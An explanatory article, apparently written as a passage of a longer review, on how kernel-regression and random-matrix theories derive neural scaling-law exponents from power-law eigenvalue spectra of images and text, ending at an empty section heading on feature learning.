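# How kernel and statistical-physics theories derive neural scaling laws from power-law data spectra

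## Scaling laws, kernels and spectra

A neural scaling law describes how a network's test loss (its average error on examples it did not train on) falls as the network gets more parameters, training data or computing power. The fall follows a power law, so each doubling of the resource shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same factor. Researchers found these laws by experiment and still disagree about the cause. One family of theories, using tools from statistical physics, traces the laws to the data. Images and text vary along many directions, and when these are ranked from most variation to least, the variation falls as a power of the rank. With more data or parameters, a model can learn more of these directions, and the ones it has not learned determine the remaining loss.

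### The empirical law

In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) the basic law takes the form

L(x) = L∞ + A·x^(-α)

Here x stands for parameters, data or compute, L∞ is the floor that remains however large x becomes, and α is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes, the excess over the floor is a straight line of slope -α. The slope can differ between regimes, so the law is a local empirical fit, not a universal theorem. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that fits that omit the floor can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two.

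Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the first systematic measurements for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. Write N for the number of parameters and n for the number of training examples, here tokens. With ample data the loss fell as N^(-0.076), and with large models and scarce data it fell as n^(-0.095). By the first formula, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters.

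Each law holds only while the other resource is plentiful. Kaplan and colleagues captured both limits in one formula:

L(N, n) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_n) + n_c/n ]^(α_n)

where N_c and n_c are fitted constants and α_N and α_n are the two exponents. Hold n fixed and let N grow. The first term dies away and the loss settles at (n_c/n)^(α_n), a plateau that only more data can lower. The same thing happens with the roles swapped. To stay off the plateau one has to grow both, and in these experiments a model eight times larger needed about five times the data.

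Later work revised the formula and exponents for this surface but kept the power law and the plateau, which a theory has to reproduce. Barkeshli and colleagues note that most later work uses a simpler sum of two power laws and a floor. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that the later Chinchilla experiments, which trained longer on more data, gave equal exponents for the two resources.

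### Covariance matrices, kernels and eigenmodes

Suppose a dataset has n examples, each a list of features such as pixel brightnesses, and every feature is shifted to average zero. The entry in row i and column j of the covariance matrix is the average of feature i times feature j over the examples. The matrix's eigenvectors are uncorrelated combinations of features, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 (both brighten together) and 0.1 (one brightens while the other dims). The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, and λ_k is its k-th entry.

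A kernel K(x, x') is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. In the set-up of Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, the learned function f minimises

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + r·‖f‖²

The first term measures the misfit on the training points. The second penalizes large fits, and its strength r is called the ridge. As r goes to zero, f passes through every training point.

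How large a fit counts as being depends on the kernel. A kernel and a distribution of inputs together split every function into eigenmodes, independent patterns φ_k with

K(x, x') = Σ_k λ_k φ_k(x) φ_k(x')

A function with coefficient c_k on mode k has ‖f‖² = Σ_k c_k²/λ_k. Modes with small eigenvalues are therefore expensive to use.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the separation of two points. The eigenmodes are then sines and cosines. This is the one-dimensional case of an example on a torus in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021). Suppose also that a wave with m cycles has eigenvalue 1/m², and that the target is 3 sin x + sin 10x. The eigenvalue is 1 for sin x and 0.01 for sin 10x, so at equal amplitude the penalty on sin 10x is a hundred times larger. With few training points, the regression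 gets the sin x term roughly right and most of the sin 10x term wrong, and it needs many more points to fit the latter accurately. The sin 10x term accounts for a tenth of the target's variance, so a fit that gets 3 sin x exactly right but omits sin 10x has a squared error of a tenth of that variance.

Bordelon and colleagues show that, in general, the average error is a sum with one term per mode, and that the error falls faster in modes with larger eigenvalues as data are added. The eigenvalues and the target's squared coefficients then describe the learning problem. In the cases of interest, the eigenvalues fall as λ_k ~ k^(-b), with b = 2 on the circle, and the squared coefficients fall as q_k² ~ k^(-a). If a model has captured the first K modes and missed the rest, the error is the sum of q_k² over k > K, which shrinks as K^(-(a-1)) when a > 1. Finding how fast K grows with n is harder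 and requires the learning-curve formulas.

The error depends on both the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's weights in the corresponding modes. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) applies the same kernel to two tasks on handwritten digits from MNIST, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were nearly the same, but the error fell faster for 0 and 1 because that target has more of its weight in the top modes.

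### Why very wide networks reduce to kernel regression

A neural network is not obviously a kernel method, but in one limit training turns it into one. Let z(x; θ) be the output of a network with parameters θ_1 to θ_N. Training starts from random values θ⁰ and adjusts them step by step down the slope of the loss, a procedure known as gradient descent. In a very wide network a great many parameters share each correction, so every one of them moves very little. Over such small moves the output is almost exactly linear in the parameters:

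z(x; θ) ≈ z(x; θ⁰) + Σ_j (θ_j − θ⁰_j)·∂z/∂θ_j

The derivatives, evaluated at the parameters' starting values, act as N fixed features of the input x, and training only sets the weights on them. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the product of their jth features, summed over j.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They proved that the kernel converges to a fixed one as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide. According to the restatement of the theorem in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), this limit depends only on the number of layers. Training the network until it fits its data perfectly is then equivalent to kernel regression with the NTK and a vanishing ridge. This makes theoretical analysis much easier, because the kernel problem is convex, while the loss surface of an ordinary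 network has many valleys. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) treats this difference as central to the approach.

The features never change in this limit. Networks of practical width alter their internal representation of the data as they train, which is called feature learning, and the limit leaves this out. Every parameter contributes exactly one feature in the NTK, so N can stand for the number of parameters or the number of features.

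### The spectra of images and text

Whether b is meaningful for real data is an empirical question. Maloney and colleagues computed covariance spectra for two datasets, CIFAR-10 and WikiText. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, each with 3,072 input features (32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels). WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, for which they used the 768-dimensional vectors that the language model GPT-2 assigns to tokens.

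In both spectra, the eigenvalues follow an approximate power law from about rank 10 onward, then drop steeply towards zero as the rank nears the number of examples or the number of input features, whichever is smaller. Adding examples or input features extends the power law to higher ranks. With the sample size fixed, spectra from a random subset of the pixels or embedding components follow the power law over fewer ranks than spectra from the full set.

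Neither spectrum has a gap between large and small eigenvalues. Principal component analysis, the standard method for compressing data, works best when there is one. If ten eigenvalues are large and the rest are tiny, ten directions hold nearly all the variance, one can discard the others as noise, and a model that has learned the ten has little to gain from further data. A power-law spectrum has no such cutoff. If b is 1.5, for example, the variance beyond rank K falls as K^(-0.5), so halving the remaining variance always takes four times as many directions.

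This is decent but not overwhelming evidence for a power law. The range from rank 10 to the last feature spans about two and a half orders of magnitude for the images and just under two for the text, and the steep drop takes up part of that range. Maloney and colleagues require only an approximate power law, and say that another kind of process, such as a log-normal one, would work as well if its spectrum looked similar over the relevant range. The covariance of the inputs contains no information about the target, so these measurements are evidence about b but not about a.

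A spectrum of 3,072 eigenvalues also cannot by itself account for improvement in models with millions of parameters. Maloney and colleagues therefore passed 15,000 CIFAR-10 images through random features, whose weights are random and stay untrained while only a final linear layer learns. A purely linear map added only zero eigenvalues. When they set negative outputs to zero (the common ReLU nonlinearity), the power law continued past rank 3,072 and extended further with more features, until it was limited by the number of images. The smaller of N and n thus sets the number of useful directions, and this limit produces the plateau in their solved random-feature model.

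The loss may follow a power law even when the data does not. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random graph that has no power-law statistics, and still measured power-law loss curves.

### Two rival explanations

The manifold account in Sharma and Kaplan's *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022) supposes that a trained network maps its data onto a manifold, a surface of low intrinsic dimension d. This dimension can be estimated from the distances between nearest neighbours. The network then approximates a smooth function on the surface by dividing it into cells. About s^(-d) cells of side s are needed to cover the surface, so N parameters allow cells of side about N^(-1/d). ReLU networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and the error of a flat piece on a smooth function is of order s². The squared error is therefore of order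 s⁴, so the loss scales as N^(-4/d), with an exponent of about 4/d. Strictly, 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with special structure can be easier to approximate than a generic one. If the exponent equalled 4/d, the language-model value of 0.076 would correspond to d of about 53. The preprint, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), reports a measured dimension of at least 90 for GPT-type models, which is consistent with the bound but puts the exponent well above 4/d.

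In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive scaling laws without using the geometry of the data. They propose that prediction depends on discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. The k-th most common quantum is useful on a fraction of examples proportional to k^(-(1+α)). Networks learn the quanta in order of frequency, and in the simplest version each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples where it applies. The loss left after the first K quanta is then proportional to the sum of the remaining frequencies, which falls as K^(-α). If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, K is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(-α). On this view, a smooth loss curve is an average over many small jumps. They say that their riskiest assumption is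 probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth process might be a simpler description.

The kernel theory of Bordelon and colleagues is older than both the manifold and quanta accounts and grew out of work on Gaussian processes and statistical physics. Maloney and colleagues began from measured spectra, and remark that the large latent space their model needs is surprising if data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Neither theory assumes cells or skills, so the result can be read either way. An eigenmode might be a skill, so that the sorted spectrum resembles the sorted list of quanta, or it might be a wave of a certain wavelength, so that moving down the spectrum resolves the manifold in more detail. Among the spectral theorists, only Bahri and colleagues, who include Sharma and Kaplan, start from the manifold and derive the decay of the spectrum from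 the manifold's dimension.

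## How kernel regression error follows from the spectrum

To derive a scaling law from a spectrum, we need to know how K, the number of eigenmodes a regression has captured, grows with the number of examples n. Two groups worked this out at about the same time, one exactly for a special arrangement of data and the other approximately for any data. Both assumed that the model has as many parameters as it needs.

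### A teacher and a student on a grid

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, first trained kernel methods to distinguish images of odd and even digits in MNIST, and one group of five classes from the other in CIFAR-10. The error fell roughly as n^(-0.4) on MNIST and n^(-0.1) on CIFAR-10. The exponent changed little between a Gaussian kernel, exp(−s²/2σ²) for points a distance s apart, and a Laplace kernel, exp(−s/σ), or between regression and classification.

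The standard guarantees do not predict these numbers. If we assume only that the target's slope is bounded, the best guarantee is n^(-1/d) for data filling d dimensions, which barely falls as n grows when d is 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. There are guarantees of n^(-1/2) for targets with a finite norm ‖f‖, but in many dimensions only very smooth targets have one. The measured exponents lie between those of these two rates.

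To calculate such exponents, Spigler and colleagues used a teacher-student model, in which one process generates the data and another learns from them. The teacher draws a random target function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel K_T. The student receives the target's values at n points and fits them by ridgeless kernel regression with its own kernel K_S. Both kernels depend only on the distance between points, so each can be described by its Fourier transform, which gives its weight at each frequency w. At high frequencies, the weights fall as w^(-α_T) for the teacher and w^(-α_S) for the student. A larger α_T makes the target smoother, and a larger α_S biases the student toward smoother functions.

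Randomly placed training points make the calculation very hard. The theorem therefore puts them on a regular grid in a d-dimensional cube, with a spacing δ proportional to n^(-1/d). The mean squared error then falls as n^(-β), with

β = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d

The reason is that a grid cannot tell certain waves apart. On the whole numbers, for example, a wave with 0.1 cycles per unit takes exactly the same values as one with 1.1 cycles per unit. The data fix only the sum of the amplitudes in such a family of waves. The student splits this sum in proportion to its own kernel's weights, so nearly all of it goes to the lowest frequency. This causes two kinds of error:

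- The student mistakes the teacher's waves above a frequency of about 1/δ for slower ones. Their total power is of order δ^(α_T − d).
- It also hands a small share of each slow wave to that wave's fast partners. The share is of order δ^(α_S), which makes the squared error of order δ^(2α_S).

As δ shrinks, the term with the smaller exponent dominates, and substituting δ ~ n^(-1/d) gives the theorem.

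For a Laplace kernel, α is d + 1, and β is only 1/d if teacher and student both use one. A Gaussian kernel's weights fall faster than any power, so with a Gaussian teacher and a Laplace student, the student kernel limits the rate and β = 2 + 2/d. Spigler and colleagues simulated both cases with random points on spheres, and the fitted exponents approached the predictions as n grew. They conjecture that the theorem holds for random points in general, since the distance between neighbours shrinks as n^(-1/d) either way, but a proof is feasible only in one dimension.

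For a target of given smoothness, the error still falls more slowly in higher dimensions. When the student does not limit the exponent, β = 2s/d, where s = (α_T − d)/2 is roughly the number of derivatives the target has. An exponent of 0.4 in 784 dimensions would require a target with about 157 derivatives, which is hard to believe of handwritten digits. The exponent is more plausible because images fill far fewer dimensions than they have pixels (about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, by the same paper's estimate).

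### The tail sum, tested on images

The theorem becomes simpler in terms of mode rank. The number of waves with frequency below w grows as w^d, so a wave of frequency w has a rank k of about w^d. The student's eigenvalues then fall as k^(-b) with b = α_S/d, the target's squared coefficients fall as k^(-a) with a = α_T/d, and

β = min(a − 1, 2b)

In the usual case a − 1 is the smaller of the two. Then n examples fix about the first n modes, and the error is the power left in the tail:

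error ~ Σ_(k>n) q_k² ~ n^(-(a−1))

The rule no longer involves frequencies or grids, so it can be tested on real images. Spigler and colleagues computed the kernel between all pairs in a large set of images and diagonalized the resulting matrix (kernel principal component analysis). The matrix's eigenvectors approximate the eigenmodes, and projecting the labels onto them gives the q_k². The fits gave a = 1.36 for MNIST and 1.07 for CIFAR-10. The table compares the predicted and measured exponents and lists the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error, 2^(1/β).

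| Images | Measured β | Data needed to halve the error | Predicted β = a − 1 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 0.4 | about 6 times | 0.36 | about 7 times |
| CIFAR-10 | about 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 0.07 | about 20,000 times |

The agreement is good for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, β is so small that a difference of 0.03 between the exponents changes the data requirement twentyfold, so the prediction would be a poor guide to how much data to collect. The value of a also comes from the labels, so the test supports the rule that connects a to the learning curve but doesn't explain why a is 1.36 for digits. It also doesn't explain why two different kernels give the same exponent, which the paper lists as an open problem.

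### The error in each mode

The tail sum treats each mode as either learned or not. Bordelon and colleagues calculated how much error remains in each mode for any kernel, target and input distribution, with or without a ridge penalty.

The training set enters the average error only through one matrix,

G = (Λ^(-1) + ΦΦᵀ/r)^(-1)

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and Φ lists the value of every eigenmode at every training point. With no data, G is just Λ. Suppose now that one more example arrives, and let φ be the list of mode values at that point. A standard identity for matrix inverses gives the change exactly:

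G → G − Gφφᵀ G/(r + φᵀ Gφ)

To find the typical change one has to average this fraction over the possible examples, and here Bordelon and colleagues approximate. They average the numerator and the denominator separately. Treating n as a continuous quantity then turns the step-by-step update into a differential equation, which they solve. In the notation used here, the solution is

E_k = q_k² (1 + nλ_k/κ)^(-2) / (1 − nΓ/κ²)

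κ = r + Σ_j λ_j/(1 + nλ_j/κ)

Γ = Σ_j λ_j²/(1 + nλ_j/κ)²

The total error is the sum of the errors E_k in each mode k. The quantity κ acts as an effective ridge. It appears on both sides of its equation, so in general one finds it numerically.

The formulas are easier to read in terms of the fraction

f_k = nλ_k/(κ + nλ_k)

The numerator of E_k equals q_k²(1 − f_k)², so f_k measures how much of mode k the regression has recovered. It is near 0 while nλ_k is far below κ, reaches one half when nλ_k = κ, and approaches 1 beyond that. In this sense the regression learns a mode once nλ_k exceeds κ. The equation for κ rearranges to

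Σ_k f_k = n(1 − r/κ)

Without a ridge, the recovered fractions therefore add up to exactly n, which makes precise the statement that n examples fix about n modes. The denominator of E_k, 1 − Σ_k f_k²/n, is the same for every mode. It accounts for the error that unlearned modes cause in the estimates of the others, since the fit has to match training values to which the unlearned modes also contribute.

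With λ_k = k^(-2), no ridge and n = 1,000, approximating the sums by integrals puts the half-learned mode at rank 2n/π, or about 637. Mode 100 is then 98% recovered and mode 2,000 only 9%, so the transition from learned to unlearned modes is gradual. The spillover doubles the error in every mode, but because this factor is the same at any large n, it does not change the exponent.

For general power laws without a ridge, κ shrinks as n^(1−b) and the half-learned rank K grows in proportion to n. Modes well beyond K contribute their full q_k², which sums to n^(-(a−1)). Each mode well below K has an error that falls as n^(-2b). The slower of the two sets the total:

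error ~ n^(-min(a−1, 2b))

This exponent matches the one from the grid theorem. An early preprint by Bordelon and colleagues missed the case in which 2b is smaller, and they corrected it after Spigler and colleagues derived both cases from the preprint's formula. It also follows that a kernel should have b of at least (a − 1)/2, because a smaller b limits how fast the error falls.

A fixed ridge changes the exponent. The effective ridge κ falls with n only until it comes close to r, at n of about r^(-1/(b−1)), and then stays there. From that point K grows only as (n/r)^(1/b), and

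error ~ n^(-min(a−1, 2b)/b)

With a = b = 2 and r = 0.001, the error falls as 1/n up to about a thousand examples and as n^(-1/2) after that. Halving the error then takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

The faster exponent for ridgeless regression, and the conclusion that a ridge only does harm, both assume noiseless labels. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, include noise for Gaussian inputs whose variances fall as k^(-b). When b is above 1 and there is no ridge, the error caused by noise levels off at a constant as data grows. With a fixed ridge, it falls to zero.

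Bordelon and colleagues also derived the same formulas with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. They write G as a Gaussian integral divided by a normalizing factor that depends on the random dataset. This ratio is hard to average directly, so they compute the average for a whole number of identical copies of the system, assume that the copies are interchangeable, and extend the result to zero copies. It is reassuring that two such different derivations give the same equations, although each includes an unproven step.

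### Staircases and smooth curves

Highly symmetric data do not give a power law. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between two points. The eigenmodes are then spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sines and cosines, and by symmetry all harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. When d is large, there are about d^m/m! harmonics of degree m, each with an eigenvalue of order d^(-m). Modes with equal eigenvalues reach the threshold nλ_k = κ together, so the regression learns a whole degree at a time. At n = c·d^m, with c large, the formula gives almost no error in degrees below m, no progress in degrees above m, and an error in degree m that falls as 1/c².

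Bordelon and colleagues saw this staircase with a Gaussian kernel on Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, where there are 20 modes of degree one and 210 of degree two. With a small ridge, the error dropped sharply near n = 20 and again near n = 210. Larger ridges made these drops more gradual. By the same count, the next drop would come near n = 1,540.

Smooth scaling therefore needs a spectrum without such plateaus. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) shows that unequal variances in the data can produce one, for Gaussian inputs and kernels that are polynomials of the dot product. Up to constant factors, each kernel eigenvalue is a product of input variances. For example, the mode from x_1²x_3 has an eigenvalue proportional to σ_1²σ_3, where σ_j is the variance of input direction j. If all the variances are equal, all products of the same degree are equal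 too, and the spectrum is a staircase. If the variances fall as j^(-b), the products spread out and different degrees begin to overlap. Only finitely many gaps remain for any b above 0, and for b above 1 the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^(-b), just like the variances. This result links the spectrum of raw data, such as the covariance spectra that Maloney and colleagues measured, to the spectrum of a nonlinear kernel.

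Rizzi and colleagues derived the resulting learning curves. For b between 0 and 1, the curve is still a softened staircase, but some of its steps move. If the target lies mostly along high-variance directions, the regression can learn the target's degree-m part from about d^(m(1−b)) examples instead of d^m. With d = 100, b = 0.5 and m = 2, that is about 100 examples instead of 10,000. For b above 1, the curve can be a true power law, but only if the target's coefficients fall fast enough. If they fall more slowly than a threshold rate, learning stays abrupt even though the spectrum is smooth.

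### Checks on networks and later proofs

The formula describes kernels, so Bordelon and colleagues also trained finite-width networks and compared them with the neural tangent kernel (NTK) prediction. A two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units followed the predicted curves when learning targets made of harmonics of a single degree in 30 dimensions. A four-layer network with 500 units per layer also followed them, beginning to learn degree two only after about 200 examples and making no progress on degree four over the range tested. The match was also close in a third test, where the target was a random two-layer network containing harmonics of many degrees.

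To test the formula on real data, they computed the eigenvalues and target coefficients of a three-layer NTK on 8,000 MNIST images, then predicted the error after training on part of the set. The errors of kernel regression and a trained network both agreed with the prediction. The spectrum came from all 8,000 images, including those held out for testing, so the experiment shows that the formula gives the right curve when the spectrum is known, but not that it can forecast the curve from a small sample.

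Spigler and colleagues described the approximations behind the formula as uncontrolled, meaning that nothing bounds the error they introduce. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) largely removed this objection in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* by proving the formula in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion, assuming the features are jointly Gaussian.

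Real kernel features are not Gaussian. On a circle, for example, sin x determines cos x up to its sign. Loureiro and colleagues argue that this seldom matters for ridge regression, because its error depends only on the sample and population covariances, which, according to random matrix theory, behave alike for a broad class of distributions. Their tests partly support this. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the theory matched the error of ridge regression on features from a trained network, with deviations as n approached the size of the whole dataset. The theory failed for the classification error of the same predictions and for logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 images.

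These failures matter for scaling laws because language models minimize a logarithmic loss, as logistic regression does, rather than a squared error. The exponent may be more robust than the full curve, since Spigler and colleagues measured nearly the same exponents for classification and regression. But they observed this on only two image sets, and no theorem covers it.

The proof also concerned an infinite limit. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) gives explicit error bounds at finite n, and its predictions agree closely with experiments, even for small n and for curves with several peaks. It relies on assumptions about the features that are hard to verify, and applying it still requires the kernel's exact eigenmodes.

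Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, remove that last requirement. They approximate each eigenmode by a Hermite polynomial (the natural polynomials for Gaussian data) in the principal components, and its eigenvalue by a product of data variances times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. They proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. It also predicted learning curves on photographs from ImageNet, house numbers from SVHN and the synthetic CIFAR-10-like images of CIFAR-5m, without building or diagonalizing a kernel matrix. Estimating the target's coefficients still requires labels.

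The approximation fails when the kernel is too narrow. For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, it also fails when the data have too few effective dimensions. It becomes less accurate as the data become simpler and less Gaussian, so it is more accurate on CIFAR than on MNIST and least accurate on tabular data.

Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer networks in a regime where the features change, using single Hermite polynomials as targets. The training time needed to reach a given error was roughly proportional to λ^(-1/2), where λ is the predicted kernel eigenvalue. So, at least among these artificial targets, the ones that are harder for the kernel also took longer for feature-learning networks to learn. This result concerns training time rather than the number of examples needed.

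## When both parameters and data are limited

The kernel formulas assume unlimited parameters, so they cannot produce the plateau that a small network reaches when data are plentiful. Maloney and colleagues solved a minimal model in which parameters and data can each be limited, using random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices.

### A model with two bottlenecks

The model has four parts:

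- Each example consists of M independent Gaussian numbers x_1 to x_M, the latent features. Their variances are λ_k = λ_1·k^(-(1+α)).
- The label is a weighted sum of all M latent features, y = Σ_k w_k x_k, with random weights w_k of the same typical size.
- The learner sees only N random features, each a linear combination of the latent ones, φ_j = Σ_k u_jk x_k.
- Ridge regression on n examples sets the weights that turn the N features into a prediction.

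The model projects a latent space of dimension M down to a smaller set of features, with M larger than both N and n. A real network instead computes many nonlinear features from fewer inputs. The projected features still share the key property of a real network's features, a power-law spectrum whose length is the smaller of N and n, and the projection keeps the mathematics tractable.

Simpler models do not behave like this. If all the variances are equal and the regression uses the latent features directly, so that N = M, the loss without a ridge is proportional to 1 − n/N, so it falls linearly to zero rather than as a power law. When the regression uses the latent features directly, enlarging the model also makes the task harder, because the label depends on every feature.

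In the kernel theory's notation, the mode x_k/√λ_k has unit variance and its coefficient in the label is w_k√λ_k. The squared coefficients therefore fall at the same rate as the eigenvalues, so a = b = 1 + α. The kernel exponent min(a − 1, 2b) then equals α.

### The solved loss

With no ridge and no label noise, the average test loss is

L = (σ²/2M)·κ(N)/(1 − N/n) for N < n

L = (σ²/2M)·κ(n)/(1 − n/N) for N > n

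where σ²/M is the variance of the label weights and κ(m) solves

Σ_k mλ_k/(κ + mλ_k) = m

This is the ridgeless equation for the effective ridge κ in the kernel theory, with the smaller of N and n in place of the number of examples. As N goes to infinity, the loss reduces to the kernel result. For m far below M, κ(m) is proportional to m^(-α), so the scarcer resource sets the power law and the plateau.

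Swapping N and n leaves the loss unchanged. The regression uses an N-by-n table of feature values, which is the product of a random matrix of feature weights and a random matrix of data. Transposing the table swaps the roles of the two matrices. The symmetry is exact only without label noise, because that noise is added to examples, not to features.

The loss diverges at N = n, where the fit has as many weights as examples and only one set of weights reproduces all the labels. Because the N features carry incomplete information about the latent ones, matching the labels exactly can require very large weights. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit, and the ridgeless solution is the smallest of them. As N grows, the loss therefore falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

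A ridge removes the peak. Maloney and colleagues could not find the best ridge analytically, so they searched for it numerically in simulations. The resulting losses closely followed

L = L0·(1/N + 1/n)^α

with L0 taken from the ridgeless solution. This is the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models, with equal exponents for the two resources. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) later extended the solution to a non-zero ridge.

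The table shows both formulas for α = 1 and n = 1,000, with M much larger. Losses are given as multiples of the loss with unlimited features.

| Features N | Loss without a ridge | Loss with the best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 2 |
| 1,333 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1 |

With the best ridge, going from 1,000 to 2,000 features cuts the loss by 25%, and adding any number of features cuts it by at most half. Doubling both the number of features N and the number of examples n halves it. Since n examples determine about n modes and the model needs a feature for each, growing only one of the two soon brings little benefit. The ratio of N to n should stay constant, but the two need not be equal. Maloney and colleagues conclude that the regime of practical interest is N comparable to n with a suitable ridge, rather than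 N far above n, which much of deep-learning theory has studied.

### What happens beyond M

As the number of features approaches M, the simulated loss drops below the fitted formula. Subtracting L0/M^α from the formula restores the agreement for N and n up to M.

Once N and n both exceed M, the features determine all M latent values and the examples determine all M label weights, so the loss is exactly zero if the labels contain no noise. With label noise of variance σ_ε² and no ridge, the loss for large N is (σ_ε²/2)/(n/M − 1), which falls as 1/n whatever the value of α. The loss therefore falls more slowly than it did before n exceeded M if α is above 1, and faster if α is below 1, as in the language-model measurements.

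A change of slope to 1/n could therefore reveal the size of the latent space of text. Maloney and colleagues saw no such change in the language-model results of the time and suggested estimating M by fitting future results. They caution that the 1/n law assumes independent noise in each example, which may not hold when a model learns to predict text.

### How nonlinear layers lengthen the spectrum

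The model assumes a large latent space, but an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. A linear layer can't add independent features to these. A layer that squares its weighted sums can draw on 307,720 different products of two pixels, and other nonlinearities add products of higher degree. This is how the random ReLU features of CIFAR-10 images could continue the power law past the number of input dimensions.

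It is not obvious that the exponent survives such a layer. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that it does for polynomial nonlinearities. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with eigenvalues k^(-b), where b is above 1, and a random layer computes N features with a polynomial of degree p. Up to constant factors, the features then have eigenvalues

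λ_k ~ ((log k)^(p−1)/k)^b

for nearly all ranks up to N. For p of 2 or more, the number of inputs has to be somewhat larger than N^(1/p), so a quadratic layer with a million features needs a little over a thousand inputs.

The logarithm may explain why Maloney and colleagues saw the exponent decrease slightly after a ReLU layer, in both natural and synthetic data. A slowly growing numerator makes a power law look flatter over any limited range. For b = 1.31, Paquette and colleagues calculated the spectra after quadratic and cubic layers and fitted slopes of only 1.06 to 1.17 between ranks 11 and 200. A random ReLU layer also flattened the fitted slope, though the theorem does not cover ReLU.

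The flattening could still matter in practice. In Maloney and colleagues' model, the loss exponent is α = b − 1, so a drop in b from 1.31 to 1.17 would reduce α from 0.31 to 0.17. Because of the logarithm, the eigenvalues for a cubic layer also reach their asymptotic form only far beyond rank 10,000.

### A longer spectrum is not enough

Maloney and colleagues also tested whether their synthetic data could replace real inputs. They projected the latent features down to 784 inputs and passed these through a random ReLU layer. The resulting spectrum continued past rank 784, as it did for MNIST. But with 20,000 ReLU features, the loss stopped falling once n passed 784. When the same layer was used to distinguish 7s from 9s in MNIST, the loss kept falling as a power law until the roughly 12,000 available images ran out.

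Their explanation is that the projection to 784 inputs discards latent directions on which the labels depend, and random nonlinear features are not expected to align with those directions. For these data, no nonlinear feature could have helped, because the latent features are jointly Gaussian and the label is linear in them. The best possible prediction from the inputs is therefore linear too, and the part of the label it misses is independent of the inputs. The ReLU layer adds eigenvalues, but the predictable part of the target has no weight in the new modes.

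In images, by contrast, the pixels contain nearly everything needed to tell a 7 from a 9, and the label depends on them nonlinearly. So, as in kernel regression, predicting the loss on real data also requires the target's coefficients q_k², here in the modes that the network makes available. The random-feature model avoids this requirement by tying a to b.

### How the loss falls during training

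The results so far describe the model after training, so they cannot explain how the loss depends on training time or compute. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, studied the training dynamics of regression on N Gaussian features with eigenvalues k^(-(1+α)).

After training time t, the error in the weight of mode k has shrunk by a factor of roughly exp(−nλ_k t). The regression has then learned the modes with nλ_k t above about 1, which extend to a rank of about (nt)^(1/(1+α)). For large N the unlearned modes leave a loss of

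L ~ (nt)^(-α/(1+α))

More data can substitute for longer training. With α = 1, quadrupling either one halves the loss. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores chance differences between training sets. These differences couple the modes, so slowly learned modes also delay the others.

Kramp and colleagues add random noise to the training steps. The noise accumulates in the weights while the error from unlearned modes shrinks, so the test loss reaches a minimum and then rises. The best time to stop is inversely proportional to the noise strength and depends on neither n nor N. The loss at that time falls with data as n^(-α/(1+α)), the same exponent that the kernel theory gives for a fixed ridge when a = b = 1 + α. This supports using a ridge as a stand-in for early stopping, which Kaplan and colleagues used to regularize their language models.

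### The feature-learning objection

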